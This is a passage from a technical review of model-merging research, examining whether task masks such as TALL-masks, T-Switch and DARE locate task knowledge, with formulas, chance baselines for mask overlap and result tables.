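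Pretrained weights already hold a lot of useful knowledge, so these masks had good material to choose from. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues removed that advantage in "What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" (2020). They left the weights at their random values and searched only for which ones to keep. A large random network masked this way matched a smaller, fully trained one on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. Everything the masked network had learned about ImageNet was therefore in the mask.

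TALL-masks come from a formula rather than a search, so they have less freedom to adapt to a task. But the formula uses the finished task vector, which is itself the result of training on the task.

Some guarantees for masking methods hold for any merged vector, even random noise. *EMR-Merging*, for example, includes a proof that its masks never move the merged vector further from a task's own vector. The mask sets every entry whose sign differs from the task's to zero, and zero is always closer to the task's value than a number with the wrong sign.

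Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, come close to testing this. They added a task vector from one pretrained model to another with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Such transfers often fail, since some of the changes may increase the new model's loss. To avoid this, they used a few labelled examples to estimate which direction of change in each of the new model's weights would reduce the loss, and kept only the entries of the vector that pointed that way. In tests on images and language, the masked vector consistently did better than the full one.

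Their proof that this works for small enough steps is short. If g_i is the gradient for weight i, adding the masked vector changes the loss by about

Σ g_i·m_i·τ_i = −Σ m_i·|g_i|·|τ_i|

which cannot be positive. Again, τ could be any list of numbers. The old vector may well have contributed something useful in practice, but the guarantee comes entirely from the mask.

### Keeping only the signs

BitDelta (2024), by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, stores a task vector in one bit per weight without using a merged vector. It keeps the sign of each weight's change and replaces the sizes of the changes in each weight matrix with a single number. This number starts as the average absolute change, which minimizes the squared error, and BitDelta then adjusts it so that the model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model. Large language models compressed this way kept most of what they had gained from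 fine-tuning.

In the random model, the signs of the task vector alone have a cosine of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 with the task vector. A TALL-mask uses the same number of bits per task, plus the merged vector, and reaches only 0.60.

*Less is More* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces T-Switch, which also drops the smallest changes. For each task, it stores a mask marking the largest half of the changes, the signs of those changes and one scaling number. Formally, it still applies the masks to a shared vector, but every entry of that vector is 1. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, T-Switch scored 90.98%, against 91.01% for the separate models. It lost a little more on eight language tasks with RoBERTa, where the average fell from 0.856 to 0.843, mostly because of one grammar test.

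A vector of ones contains nothing about any task, so here the stored bits must supply all the task information, and evidently they can. T-Switch stores up to two bits per weight, while a TALL-mask stores only one. Kuo and colleagues show that one bit can be enough if fine-tuning is designed for it. Their method, SIFT-Masks, draws a random sign for every weight before any training. Fine-tuning on each task can then move a weight only in the direction of its sign or leave it unchanged, and the task's mask marks the weights that moved.

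The signs of the merged vector therefore come from the random draw, and its magnitudes are averages over all the tasks. With 200 authors in the merge, the unmasked model did no better than the pretrained one, while the masked models gave the right answers a probability of 99%. Kuo and colleagues say that training on one of these authors hardly affects the others, so the averages can't have contained much about any single author, and nearly everything specific to an author must have been in the mask.

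### What the merged vector contributes

So far the evidence suggests that a mask can account for the recovery. The merged vector may be able to do so as well. In the random model, it holds some information about each task before anyone applies a mask. The standard formula for a signal in Gaussian noise puts this at

½ log₂(1 + 1/7) ≈ 0.096 bits per weight

or about 8.5 million bits for ViT-B/32. That is far less than a mask can hold but still about 40 times the list of MNIST labels.

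A compression method from Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *RanDeS*, shows that a network can make use of this information without a task-specific mask. Before adding the task vectors, RanDeS flips the signs of randomly chosen columns in each weight matrix, with a different random pattern for each task. To recover task t, it applies that task's flips to the sum again. Flipping twice changes nothing, so τ_t comes back exactly, while the other tasks' changes stay scrambled:

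recovered vector = τ_t + scrambled changes from the other tasks

The full method also shuffles whole layers of the same type. For each task, it stores only a random seed, a short number from which a computer can regenerate the same pattern. The seed does not depend on the task's data or weights.

On eight image tasks, RanDeS recovered 99.6% of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.2% for ordinary task arithmetic. If the eight vectors are equally long, each recovered vector has a cosine of only about 0.35 with the original. ViT-B/32 can evidently tolerate a lot of noise, as long as the noise is random.

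Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between 77.2% and 99.6% to how the other tasks' changes add up. The sum of seven unrelated vectors of length 1 has a squared length of 7. If each pair has a cosine of 0.1, the squared length rises to 7 + 42 × 0.1 = 11.2. Scrambling the changes removes this similarity, which reduces the interference. Scrambling probably also helps because the changes no longer affect the network's features in a coherent way.

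This is good evidence for Wang and colleagues' broader view that adding task vectors need not erase them, but weaker evidence about their own merged vectors, which are plain sums without scrambling. *HR-Merge* (2026) finds that conventional merging loses some task information. It restores the largest 10% of what the merged model lacks from each task's update, which improves that task and harms the others. However, the restored values come from the original task vectors, so this result does not show what a mask could have found in the merged vector.

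These are the results of three methods on the same eight image tasks with ViT-B/32 (their separate models differ slightly):

| | Shared by all tasks | Stored for each task | Separate models | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanDeS | Scrambled sum of the task vectors | Random seed | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| TALL-masks | Plain sum of the task vectors | Mask | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| T-Switch | Vector of ones | Mask, signs and a scaling number | 91.0% | 91.0% |

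RanDeS keeps all the task information in the shared vector and T-Switch keeps none of it there, but they recover almost the same accuracy. TALL-masks fall somewhere in between, so a high score for them is compatible with nearly any split of the task information between the mask and the shared vector.

The location of the task information matters little to someone who only wants to save space, because the method compresses the models either way. Son and colleagues still used TALL-masks for this purpose in 2026. Their version needed 1.8 gigabytes of graphics memory for eight tasks, compared with 4.3 to 5.5 gigabytes for three methods that keep every fine-tuned model in full.

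The merged vector also supplies the magnitudes, which a TALL-mask does not hold. Its signs are probably the more valuable contribution, because T-Switch does well with a single magnitude for the whole task. In the random model, 38% of the entries in the merged vector have the wrong sign for a given task. Among the entries that a TALL-mask keeps, the share falls to 26% at λ = 0.4 and to zero at λ = 1.

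The merged vector takes a lot of storage for what it adds. For 20 tasks, TALL-masks needs 52 bits per trainable weight on top of the pretrained weights, and the merged vector accounts for 32 of them. Storing a mask and a full set of signs for each task would take 40 bits, and storing only the signs would take 20.

### Taking the task out of the merged vector

Leaving the task out of the merge would separate the two sources in real networks, as it did in the random model. For each task t, an experimenter would:

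- add up all the task vectors except τ_t
- compute a mask from τ_t and this smaller sum, choosing λ on validation examples as usual
- apply the mask to the smaller sum, add the result to the pretrained weights and test the model on task t.

The score should be compared with those of the pretrained model, the smaller sum without a mask, and the ordinary TALL-mask. If the new mask also recovers 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy, then recovering 99% is no evidence that a task survived the merge. A score close to that of the unmasked smaller sum would mean that a mask can recover the accuracy only if the sum includes the task's own changes.

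This test needs a new mask. The original mask marks the weights where task t's change is large relative to the others' total, regardless of sign. In the random model, applying it to the other seven tasks gives a cosine of exactly 0. This would show that the original mask worked only in combination with the task's own changes, but not whether the whole procedure can succeed without them.

A good score on MNIST could also come from knowledge that MNIST shares with the other tasks. Removing MNIST from the eight image tasks still leaves SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and the set of 20 has two more collections of handwritten characters. Replacing the smaller sum with random numbers of the same typical size in each layer would rule out shared knowledge as the source.

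Nobody seems to have published this control. Wang and colleagues compare TALL-masks with simpler per-task masks, which keep the top 10% of weights, and with pruned task vectors, but the task is present in both comparisons. Kuo and colleagues come closest. Their method deletes a user's data by subtracting that user's task vector from the merge, but it also discards the user's mask, and they test the deleted tasks on the merged model without one.

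Another test would be to subtract a task's vector from the merged vector but keep its mask. A SIFT mask depends only on the task's own vector and the random signs, so it wouldn't need to be recomputed. With 500 users, subtracting one hardly changes the merged vector, so the masked model would probably still perform the deleted task well. With eight tasks, the outcome is much harder to guess. At λ = 0.4, the cosine under the random model would be 0.30 without the task and 0.57 with it, but RanDeS reached nearly full accuracy at a cosine of about 0.35.

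## Counting shared and private weights from mask overlap

Researchers also compare the masks of different tasks. They count a weight as shared if two masks keep it, and as private to one task if only that task's mask keeps it. Wang and colleagues concluded from such counts that tasks mostly use different weights, and they built a merging method that deletes the private weights. The method often works, but the counts are harder to interpret because the rule behind TALL-masks partly determines them, regardless of what the tasks have in common.

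### Measuring overlap

Suppose that mask A keeps 40 of a network's 100 weights, mask B keeps 10, and 8 weights are in both. Two measures are common:

one-sided overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The first measure divides the number of shared weights by the number in one mask, and the second divides it by the number in at least one mask.

| | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
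| One-sided overlap, as a share of A | 8/40 = 20% | 10% |
| One-sided overlap, as a share of B | 8/10 = 80% | 40% |
| Jaccard index | 8/42 = 19% | 9% |

The one-sided figures differ because the masks differ in size. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026), which compares the weights that several kinds of training change, warns that a small mask can lie mostly inside a large one yet cover only a modest part of it.

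If the masks were unrelated, mask B would contain the same share of A's weights as of any others. The chance value of a one-sided overlap is therefore the density of the other mask. For masks with densities p and q, the chance value of the Jaccard index is about

pq / (p + q − pq)

Two random masks have an expected Jaccard index of 2.6% if each keeps 5% of the weights and 67% if each keeps 80%. An index of 65% would be far above chance in the first case and slightly below it in the second. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) uses 2.6% as the chance baseline for comparing pruned image classifiers whose training examples were selected in different ways. The classifiers' masks diverged sharply during training, but their overlap stayed well above chance.

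Without such a baseline, the effect of density on mask overlap can be mistaken for a finding about the tasks. The Jaccard index of two random masks rises from 11% to 43% when their density goes from 20% to 60%. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) examines a driving model with one task vector for prediction and another for planning. The two masks overlapped more as each kept a larger share of its task vector. The paper interprets this as growing entanglement between the skills, but random masks would also overlap more at higher density.

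For more than two masks, Wang and colleagues use mask agreement, the share of weights that exactly n of the T masks keep:

α(n) = (number of weights in exactly n masks) / (number of weights)

The average number of masks per weight equals the sum of the masks' densities. Eight masks that each keep more than 12.5% of the weights must therefore overlap somewhere.

### Selfish, catastrophic and general weights

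Wang and colleagues assume that a weight is relevant to a task if the task's mask keeps it. They call a weight selfish if exactly one mask keeps it, catastrophic if none does, and general if at least two do. They also call a general weight universal if every mask keeps it.

The three-task example used earlier to derive the TALL rule contains all of these types. Task A's changes are (5, 2, 2, 2), task B's are (1, 2, −3, 2), and task C's are (0, −1, 2, 2).

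| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Masks that keep it at λ = 1 | A | A, B | A, C | none |
| Label at λ = 1 | selfish | general | general | catastrophic |
| Masks that keep it at λ = 0.4 | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Label at λ = 0.4 | selfish | general | universal | universal |

Weight 4 changes from relevant to no task to relevant to every task, although nothing about the tasks has changed.

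Wang and colleagues plotted histograms of mask agreement for 8, 14 and 20 image tasks, using both task arithmetic and TIES to merge them. TIES drops each task's smallest changes, then combines only the remaining changes that have the dominant sign at each position, usually by averaging them. Both methods produced sizeable shares of selfish and catastrophic weights. TIES produced more selfish and more universal weights than task arithmetic.

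The trimming step in TIES could explain both increases. If the method keeps the largest 20% of each task's changes, a common setting, and the positions of these changes are unrelated across tasks, then 34% of the weights have a surviving change from exactly one of eight tasks. At these weights the merged value equals that task's own change, so its mask always keeps the weight, while many of the other masks drop it. Another 17% of the weights have no surviving change, so their merged value is zero. All eight masks keep these weights under the TALL rule, because |τ_t| is never smaller than λ|0 − τ_t| when λ is at most 1. The histogram therefore counts them as universal even though their merged value is zero.

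### Consensus Merging

Wang and colleagues used these labels to improve ordinary merged models, which handle all tasks with one set of weights. Their method, Consensus Merging, keeps an entry of the merged vector only if at least k task masks keep it:

θ = θ_0 + α (m_consensus ∘ τ_MTL), where m_consensus = 1 if Σ m_t ≥ k, and 0 otherwise

Setting k = 1 removes the catastrophic weights. The default, k = 2, also removes the selfish ones. The task masks aren't needed afterwards, so the merged model takes no extra storage and users don't have to specify which task an input belongs to.

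These are the average accuracies for 20 image tasks, and for 11 language tasks with a method called (IA)³:

| | No mask | Catastrophic weights removed | Catastrophic and selfish weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 60.6% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.2% |
| ViT-L/14, task arithmetic | 74.0% | 77.7% | 78.9% |
| ViT-L/14, TIES | 75.7% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
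| (IA)³, task arithmetic | 59.7% | 60.8% | 55.7% |
| (IA)³, TIES | 56.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% |

The method raised task arithmetic's accuracy on ViT-B/32 from 60.6% to 65.4%, a useful gain for a merged model but still well below the separate models' average of 91.3%. Removing the catastrophic weights alone produced at least three quarters of the gain on each image model.

Removing selfish weights has had more mixed results. With TIES, it cancelled the whole gain on ViT-B/32 and about half of it on ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues explain that so many important weights are selfish after TIES that removing them all takes away too much. But on eight question-answering tasks with a fully fine-tuned T5-large, removing both kinds of weight raised the TIES average from 62.8% to 69.1%.

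The damage was greatest with (IA)³, which freezes the model and learns a small set of numbers that scale its activations. On the 11 tasks, removing the selfish numbers made the merged models score 3 to 4 points lower than they did with no mask. Wang and colleagues suggest that masks have a different profile with this kind of fine-tuning. Each number affects a whole unit, so there is probably less redundancy to make up for a deleted one.

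If selfish weights helped one task and harmed the rest, deleting them should help more consistently than it does. The best k depends on the merging method, the fine-tuning method and the set of tasks, so it is better to tune k on validation examples than to treat it as a boundary between useful and harmful weights.

### What the TALL rule decides in advance

The TALL rule compares a task's change to a weight with the total of the other tasks' changes to it. With two tasks, that total is the other task's change. At λ = 1, mask A keeps the weights where |τ_A| ≥ |τ_B|, and mask B keeps those where |τ_B| ≥ |τ_A|. Apart from exact ties, every weight is in exactly one mask.

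The masks are therefore exact complements, no matter how similar the tasks are. For example, two runs on the same task might give the vectors (0.50, −0.30, 0.20) and (0.51, −0.29, 0.21). The first mask keeps weight 2 and the second keeps weights 1 and 3, so the overlap is zero. All three weights count as selfish, although the two vectors are almost the same.

At lower values of λ, both masks keep a weight if neither change is more than 1/λ times as large as the other. The signs don't matter, so if one task changes a weight by +0.3 and the other by −0.3, the weight counts as shared even though the changes cancel in the merged model. For two unrelated tasks with random Gaussian updates, as in the previous section, 48% of the weights are selfish at λ = 0.4, 69% at λ = 0.6 and 100% at λ = 1.

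With more tasks, the rule also has trouble with changes that the tasks agree on. If all T tasks change a weight by the same amount v, the sum is Tv and the other tasks' total is (T − 1)v. A mask keeps the weight only if |v| ≥ λ(T − 1)|v|, or

λ ≤ 1/(T − 1)

The limit on λ is 0.143 for eight tasks and 0.053 for 20. Wang and colleagues choose λ from values between 0.2 and 0.6, so a weight that every task changes identically counts as catastrophic in all their image experiments.

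If the merged vector were an average instead of a sum, its value at this weight would be exactly v. Every mask would then keep the weight at any λ, and it would count as universal. The choice also affects ordinary weights. For eight tasks with random updates and λ = 0.4, each mask keeps 48% of the weights with a sum and 90% with an average. The sum and the average differ only in scale, and task arithmetic rescales the merged vector anyway.

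More generally, a weight can be catastrophic only if several tasks change it in the same direction. Suppose the sum S is positive and all tasks use the same λ. A mask drops the weight only if its task's change is less than λS/(1 + λ). If every mask drops it, every change is below that threshold, so more than 1 + 1/λ tasks must have made positive changes for the total to reach S. At λ = 0.4, this means at least four tasks, which is easy to satisfy when there are eight tasks. At λ = 0.2, it means at least seven.

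The opposite happens when the tasks' changes to a weight sum to nearly zero, and nearly every task's change passes the rule. In the random model with eight tasks and λ = 0.4, about 8% of the weights appear in all eight masks, compared with 0.3% for independent masks of the same density. These unrelated tasks appear to share weights because their changes cancel. A histogram of mask agreement therefore needs its own baseline, made by shuffling each task vector and repeating the whole procedure rather than by shuffling only the finished masks.

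### Why deleting catastrophic weights can still help

The tasks may agree on some catastrophic weights, and deleting these probably improves a merged model because the sum of the tasks' changes overshoots. Suppose eight tasks each change a weight by +1, so the sum is +8. With a scaling factor α of 0.3, the merged model changes the weight by +2.4, which is 1.4 too much for every task. Deleting the change leaves the weight only 1 short.

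When T tasks agree exactly on a weight, deleting it gives a smaller error than keeping it if α is greater than 2/T. This threshold is 0.25 for eight tasks and 0.1 for 20. Wang and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.1, so with 20 tasks, none of the non-zero values they tried makes keeping the weight better than deleting it.

A smaller α would correct the overshoot, but it would also weaken the other changes. At α = 0.125, eight identical changes of +1 add up to the correct +1, but a change that only one task made shrinks to an eighth of its size. Deleting the overshooting weights lets the developer use a larger α for the rest.

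This explanation fits the smaller gains with TIES, which usually averages changes instead of adding them. Removing catastrophic weights for 20 tasks on ViT-B/32 added 3.9 points with task arithmetic and 1.2 with TIES. An easy, direct test would be to replace the sum with the average only at the catastrophic weights. If accuracy rises above that of Consensus Merging with k = 1, those weights held something useful to several tasks, and the problem was only the size of the change.

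### Consensus masks in 2025 and 2026

Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, tested Consensus Merging with task arithmetic on four language models. They fine-tuned each model separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding and safety. The scores are averages relative to the fine-tuned models:

| | Task arithmetic | Consensus Merging | TIES |
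|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.521 | 0.752 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.706 | 0.942 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.048 | 1.067 | 1.108 |

The consensus mask helped a lot on two models and slightly on a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, it made instruction following and mathematics worse, and the average fell a little.

The paper's own method, METIS, merges the models five times during training instead of once at the end. After each merge, training on every task continues from the merged model, and the next merge gives more weight to the tasks on which that model did badly. Each merge also applies a consensus mask. METIS scored higher than the other methods in that table on all four models, at 0.800, 1.015, 0.935 and 1.180. The mask is not the main reason for these scores. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, merging only once caused the largest drop, while METIS without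 the mask still did well.

METIS treats identical changes differently from the original method. It compares each task's weighted change with the sum of the other tasks' weighted changes. With four equally weighted tasks, a mask keeps an identical change if the threshold is at most 1/3. Im and colleagues tune the threshold between 0.05 and 0.3, so all four masks keep the weight. Even with unequal weighting, the mask of the most heavily weighted task keeps it, so the weight can't be catastrophic. The term "catastrophic" therefore covers different weights in the two papers.

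*CALM* (2025) bases "consensus" on performance, not on how many masks keep a weight. It adds tasks to the merged model one at a time and uses unlabelled examples to train a binary mask for each addition. Each mask has to work well for all the tasks together, not just the new one. This approach avoids the built-in effects of the TALL rule, but it requires data and a search for each mask.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MergeVLA*, used these counts to diagnose why merging fails for robot control models fine-tuned with LoRA on different sets of tasks. Plain merging gave a success rate of zero. They computed TALL-style masks and found that about 75% of the weights were selfish after merging with TIES, and concluded that the tasks' updates occupy largely separate parts of the model. The selfish share fell as the number of tasks rose from two to four.

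They don't give a chance value for the 75%. For plain sums of two unrelated random updates, the selfish share could range from 48% to 100%, depending on λ, and trimming in TIES adds more selfish weights. The fall from two tasks to four is also unsurprising, because the rule pushes masks apart most strongly when there are only two. The masks were still useful. Applying them alone left success at zero, but combining them with a redesigned movement component and a separate final block for each task gave 90.2% on the main benchmark.

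### Overlap between two runs on the same task

The overlap between tasks should be compared not only with chance but also with the overlap between two runs on the same task. If two runs that learn the same thing share 60% of their weights, an overlap of 60% between different tasks is as high as one could expect. If they share only 5%, a low overlap between tasks is weak evidence that the tasks differ. Altaf similarly argues that measures of rank need both a noise baseline and matched training runs on other data.

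Mukherjee and colleagues made this comparison in their 2025 study of reinforcement learning. Their masks mark the weights whose stored values changed, so these are not TALL-masks. Each row compares two runs, and each pair of figures gives the first run and then the second:

| What differed | Mask densities | One-sided overlaps | Chance values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7%, 36.7% | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% |
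| Training data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% |

All the overlaps are well above chance, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model contains a partly transferable subnetwork. But even when two runs differed only in their random seed, about 40% of the weights that changed in one did not change in the other.

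The rows are easier to compare if we measure overlap relative to the smaller mask in each pair, since the larger mask could contain all of its weights. The overlap was 38% of the way from chance to complete overlap when only the seed differed, and 48% when the data differed. Switching from general preference data to answers to maths problems therefore did not reduce the overlap by this measure. When everything differed, the figure was 47%, though that comparison used another starting model.

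Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five reinforcement learning runs from one model with 1.5 billion weights. The runs used several algorithms and kinds of data, including mathematics, code and mixtures. In one block of the network, the average Jaccard index for each type of matrix was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They also mapped the share of runs that changed each weight, which is the same as mask agreement but counted across runs instead of tasks. The maps showed stripes along whole rows or columns, and within a single run the same pattern appeared early in training and persisted.

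The positions of changed weights seem to depend more on the starting model than on what it learns. Rounding may partly explain this, because it hides small changes to large weights. A fairer chance baseline would therefore draw random masks with the same mix of large and small weights.

Two updates can also change the same weights in unrelated directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights but have a cosine similarity of zero. This may reconcile these results with *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which concludes that independent reinforcement learning runs on the same task strengthen different, orthogonal circuits.

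Two studies of low-rank fine-tuning show that the weights of equivalent models may have little in common. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tunes three image-and-text models repeatedly with different seeds, on one task with satellite photographs and one with textures. Weight updates from different seeds had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.24, but the resulting changes in how the models matched images to descriptions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.97.

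*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports an even wider gap for models that predict brain activity. The cosine similarity between weight updates from two seeds was 0.026, while the resulting changes in predictions had a correlation of 0.934. LoRA writes an update as a product of two thin matrices, BA. Training starts from a random A and barely changes it, so updates from different seeds are nearly orthogonal regardless of what they compute.

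This matters for the robot models, which were also fine-tuned with LoRA. If their adapters started from different random matrices, the updates would look separate even if the tasks were identical. Training a second adapter for one of the tasks would show how much of the 75% is related to the tasks. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many independent random masks can support successful reinforcement learning on the same task, so masks with little overlap need not represent different abilities.

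### Overlap between grafts in a multi-task model

Comparing separately trained models always mixes differences between tasks with differences between training runs. Panigrahi and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning one RoBERTa model on eight language tasks at once and then searching for a sparse graft for each task. All the grafts take their values from the same fine-tuned model, so a weight included in two grafts has the same value in both.

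Grafts for different tasks overlapped very little. The overlap was slightly higher between similar tasks, such as SST-2 and CR (classifying the sentiment of reviews) or SNLI and MNLI (determining whether one sentence follows from another). The AdamW version described earlier gave similar results.

"Very little" overlap also needs to be judged against chance. If each graft keeps 0.01% of the weights, or about 8,500, as in the single-task experiments, two random grafts would share fewer than one weight on average. An overlap of 1% would look negligible in a chart but would be 100 times the chance value.

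Panigrahi and colleagues also tested whether one task's graft helps with another. They measured what share of the multi-task model's improvement each graft recovers:

relative gain = (grafted accuracy − pretrained accuracy) / (multi-task accuracy − pretrained accuracy)

Most grafts helped only with their own task and a few related ones, including the two similar pairs. Some effects were one-way. The graft for MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) helped with QQP (spotting duplicate questions), but the QQP graft did not help with MRPC. The graft for QNLI (judging whether a text answers a question) also helped with QQP, perhaps because both tasks involve questions.

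This is better evidence about shared knowledge than an overlap count, since it measures what the weights do. It can also show dependence in one direction. One-sided overlaps also have two values, but these differ only because the masks differ in size.

The researchers combined the grafts of several tasks by keeping every weight that was in at least one of them. For five groups of tasks, the combined grafts preserved around 70% of the improvement on the tasks in the group and on similar ones, but not on other tasks. Ten further gradient steps on the combined mask raised this to around 80%. Some of the improvement was still lost, even though the grafts barely overlapped and came from a model that could already do all eight tasks.

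Developers can also make the regions separate. In a small experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on QNLI, then on news topics, then on film reviews. With ordinary training, QNLI accuracy fell from 88.0% to 67.5% by the end. When they trained each new task only on weights outside the earlier grafts, and tested each task with its own graft and the earlier ones, QNLI accuracy was 86.5%. The other two tasks reached 90.8% and 92.5%, close to the accuracy of separate models for those tasks. Tasks can therefore use separate weights if training makes them do so, but this experiment doesn't show that they normally do.

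### Do tasks mostly use different weights?

Wang and colleagues state that "different tasks mostly use non-overlapping sets of weights". This must refer to the weights that the TALL-masks keep, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all the weights for every task. The masks can be mostly separate only if they are sparse. With 20 tasks, masks that keep more than 5% of the weights on average have to overlap. At λ = 0.4, even if the task updates were random and unrelated, each mask would keep about 48% of the weights with eight tasks and 33% with 20.

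Their merging results also fit poorly with the claim. On ViT-B/32 with 20 tasks, removing all the selfish weights after the catastrophic weights had been removed raised accuracy from 64.5% to 65.4%. If most of the weights that matter to a task were in its mask alone, this should have taken the merged model most of the way back to the pretrained one. The result does not rule out private weights, since less interference could offset some real losses, but it suggests that the general weights hold much of what the merged model can use.

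The labels are also unreliable. The TALL rule can classify identical changes as "catastrophic" and changes that cancel out as "universal", and with two tasks at λ = 1 it labels every weight private. Tasks may still use somewhat different weights. The multi-task grafts are the best evidence for this because they come from a single training run and most of them fail on unrelated tasks. But they come from one small language model, and they show only that separate subsets are sufficient.

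A better test of the claim would keep seven of the eight image tasks fixed and vary the eighth. An experimenter could compute the mask for a first MNIST run, then replace that run in turn with a second MNIST run, a different task, and a shuffled copy of the first MNIST vector, computing a mask each time. Because the other seven tasks stay the same, they affect all four masks in the same way. If the second run's mask overlaps with the first no more than the different task's mask does, the overlap does not measure what the tasks share. If neither of those masks overlaps with the first more than the shuffled copy's mask does, the masks mainly reflect the other seven tasks.

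## Whether other subsets work and what removal shows

Low overlap between two masks would show that the tasks use separate weights only if each task depended on the weights in its own mask. Most of the experiments so far tested only whether a subset of weights is enough to perform a task. To call that subset the location of an ability, we would also want evidence that no other subset works, that the ability fails without this one, and that removing it leaves other abilities intact. Many other subsets do work, including random ones, and the removal experiments give mixed results.

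### Dropping changes at random

DARE ("drop and rescale"), a method from 2023, picks its subset at random. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu et al. (2024) delete each fine-tuning change with probability p and multiply the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about a tenth of the changes remain, each ten times as large as before.

A single unit shows why this can work. The unit adds up its inputs x_j, each multiplied by a weight. Fine-tuning changed the weights by Δw_j, so it changed the sum by Σ c_j, where c_j = Δw_j·x_j. After DARE, the change in the sum is

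Σ b_j·c_j / (1 − p)

where b_j is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise. On average b_j equals 1 − p, which cancels the divisor, so the expected change is still Σ c_j. Any one random draw will miss this average, and the variance is

p/(1 − p) · Σ c_j²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when half the changes go, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Suppose the unit has 1,000 inputs and each contributes 0.01, for a total of 10:

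| Share dropped | Changes kept, on average | Multiplied by | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 32 |

The calculation works this well only because the change is spread over many inputs. If one input supplied the whole 10, dropping it with 90% probability and rescaling would give a total of 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. DARE's success is therefore evidence that the changes it thins out do not depend on a few crucial weights.

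Yu and colleagues tested DARE on models fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics or coding, and on the smaller models BERT and RoBERTa on eight language tasks. Dropping 90% of the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights usually did little harm. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still performed well after 99% of the changes were dropped, but its 7-billion and 13-billion versions did not.

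The rescaling is essential, because without it even dropping 30% or 40% of the changes made the models noticeably worse. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Yu and colleagues compared the features computed at each layer before and after dropping 90% of the changes. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it.

DARE also did better in most comparisons than keeping the largest changes, particularly at high drop rates. Rescaling doesn't help when only the largest changes are kept, because they are not a representative sample and scaling them up overshoots. With 70% of the changes dropped, 7-billion-parameter models that kept the largest changes scored 46.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Multiplying those changes by 1/(1 − p) cut the score to 0.4%.

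Yu and colleagues describe the dropped changes as extremely redundant. This is a little misleading, because the remaining changes compensate for the missing ones only after being rescaled. Similarly, being able to estimate an election result from a poll of 1,000 people doesn't make the other votes redundant.

The rescaled vector's cosine with the full task vector is only about √(1 − p), or 0.32 when 90% of the entries are removed. RanDeS, the scrambling method from the section on masks and recovery, still gave nearly full accuracy on image tasks at a similar cosine of 0.35, so language models seem to have the same tolerance for random noise.

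DARE has also been tested as a step before merging. When two task vectors each lose a random 90% of their changes, the remaining changes overlap at only about 1% of positions. If collisions at shared positions are the main problem in merging, DARE should help a lot. For BERT and RoBERTa, it changed the average result by between −0.03% and +0.84%, depending on the merging method. The gains were sometimes larger for 13-billion-parameter models, but they were uneven.

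### Where DARE breaks down

Dropping changes should do more harm when the changes are large, because the variance formula implies that doubling every change doubles the typical error. Yu and colleagues found an example in WizardCoder-Python-13B, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. When they measured WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2 instead of from Code Llama and dropped only 10% of them, scores on two programming tests fell from 63.4% and 55.4% to zero.

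Changes measured from Llama 2 were often above 0.01, while those measured from Code Llama were usually within 0.0002, a ratio of at least 50. Dropping 10% of the changes gives an error factor of √(0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.33, compared with 3 for dropping 90%. Other things being equal, dropping a tenth of the large changes should therefore cause more than five times as much error as dropping nine tenths of the small ones. The long extra training may also have stored far more in the large changes, which would separately make it harder to drop some of them.

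Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, showed that the standard multiplier is often too large. They fine-tuned BERT on CoLA (judging grammar, scored as a correlation) and SST-2 (film reviews) and then dropped 99% of the changes:

| | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dropped | 56.2 | 90.3 |
| DARE, multiplier of 100 | 4.3 | 51.0 |
| Multiplier tuned on validation data | 49.0 | 85.6 |
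| DARE after training that penalised large changes | 57.2 | 88.2 |

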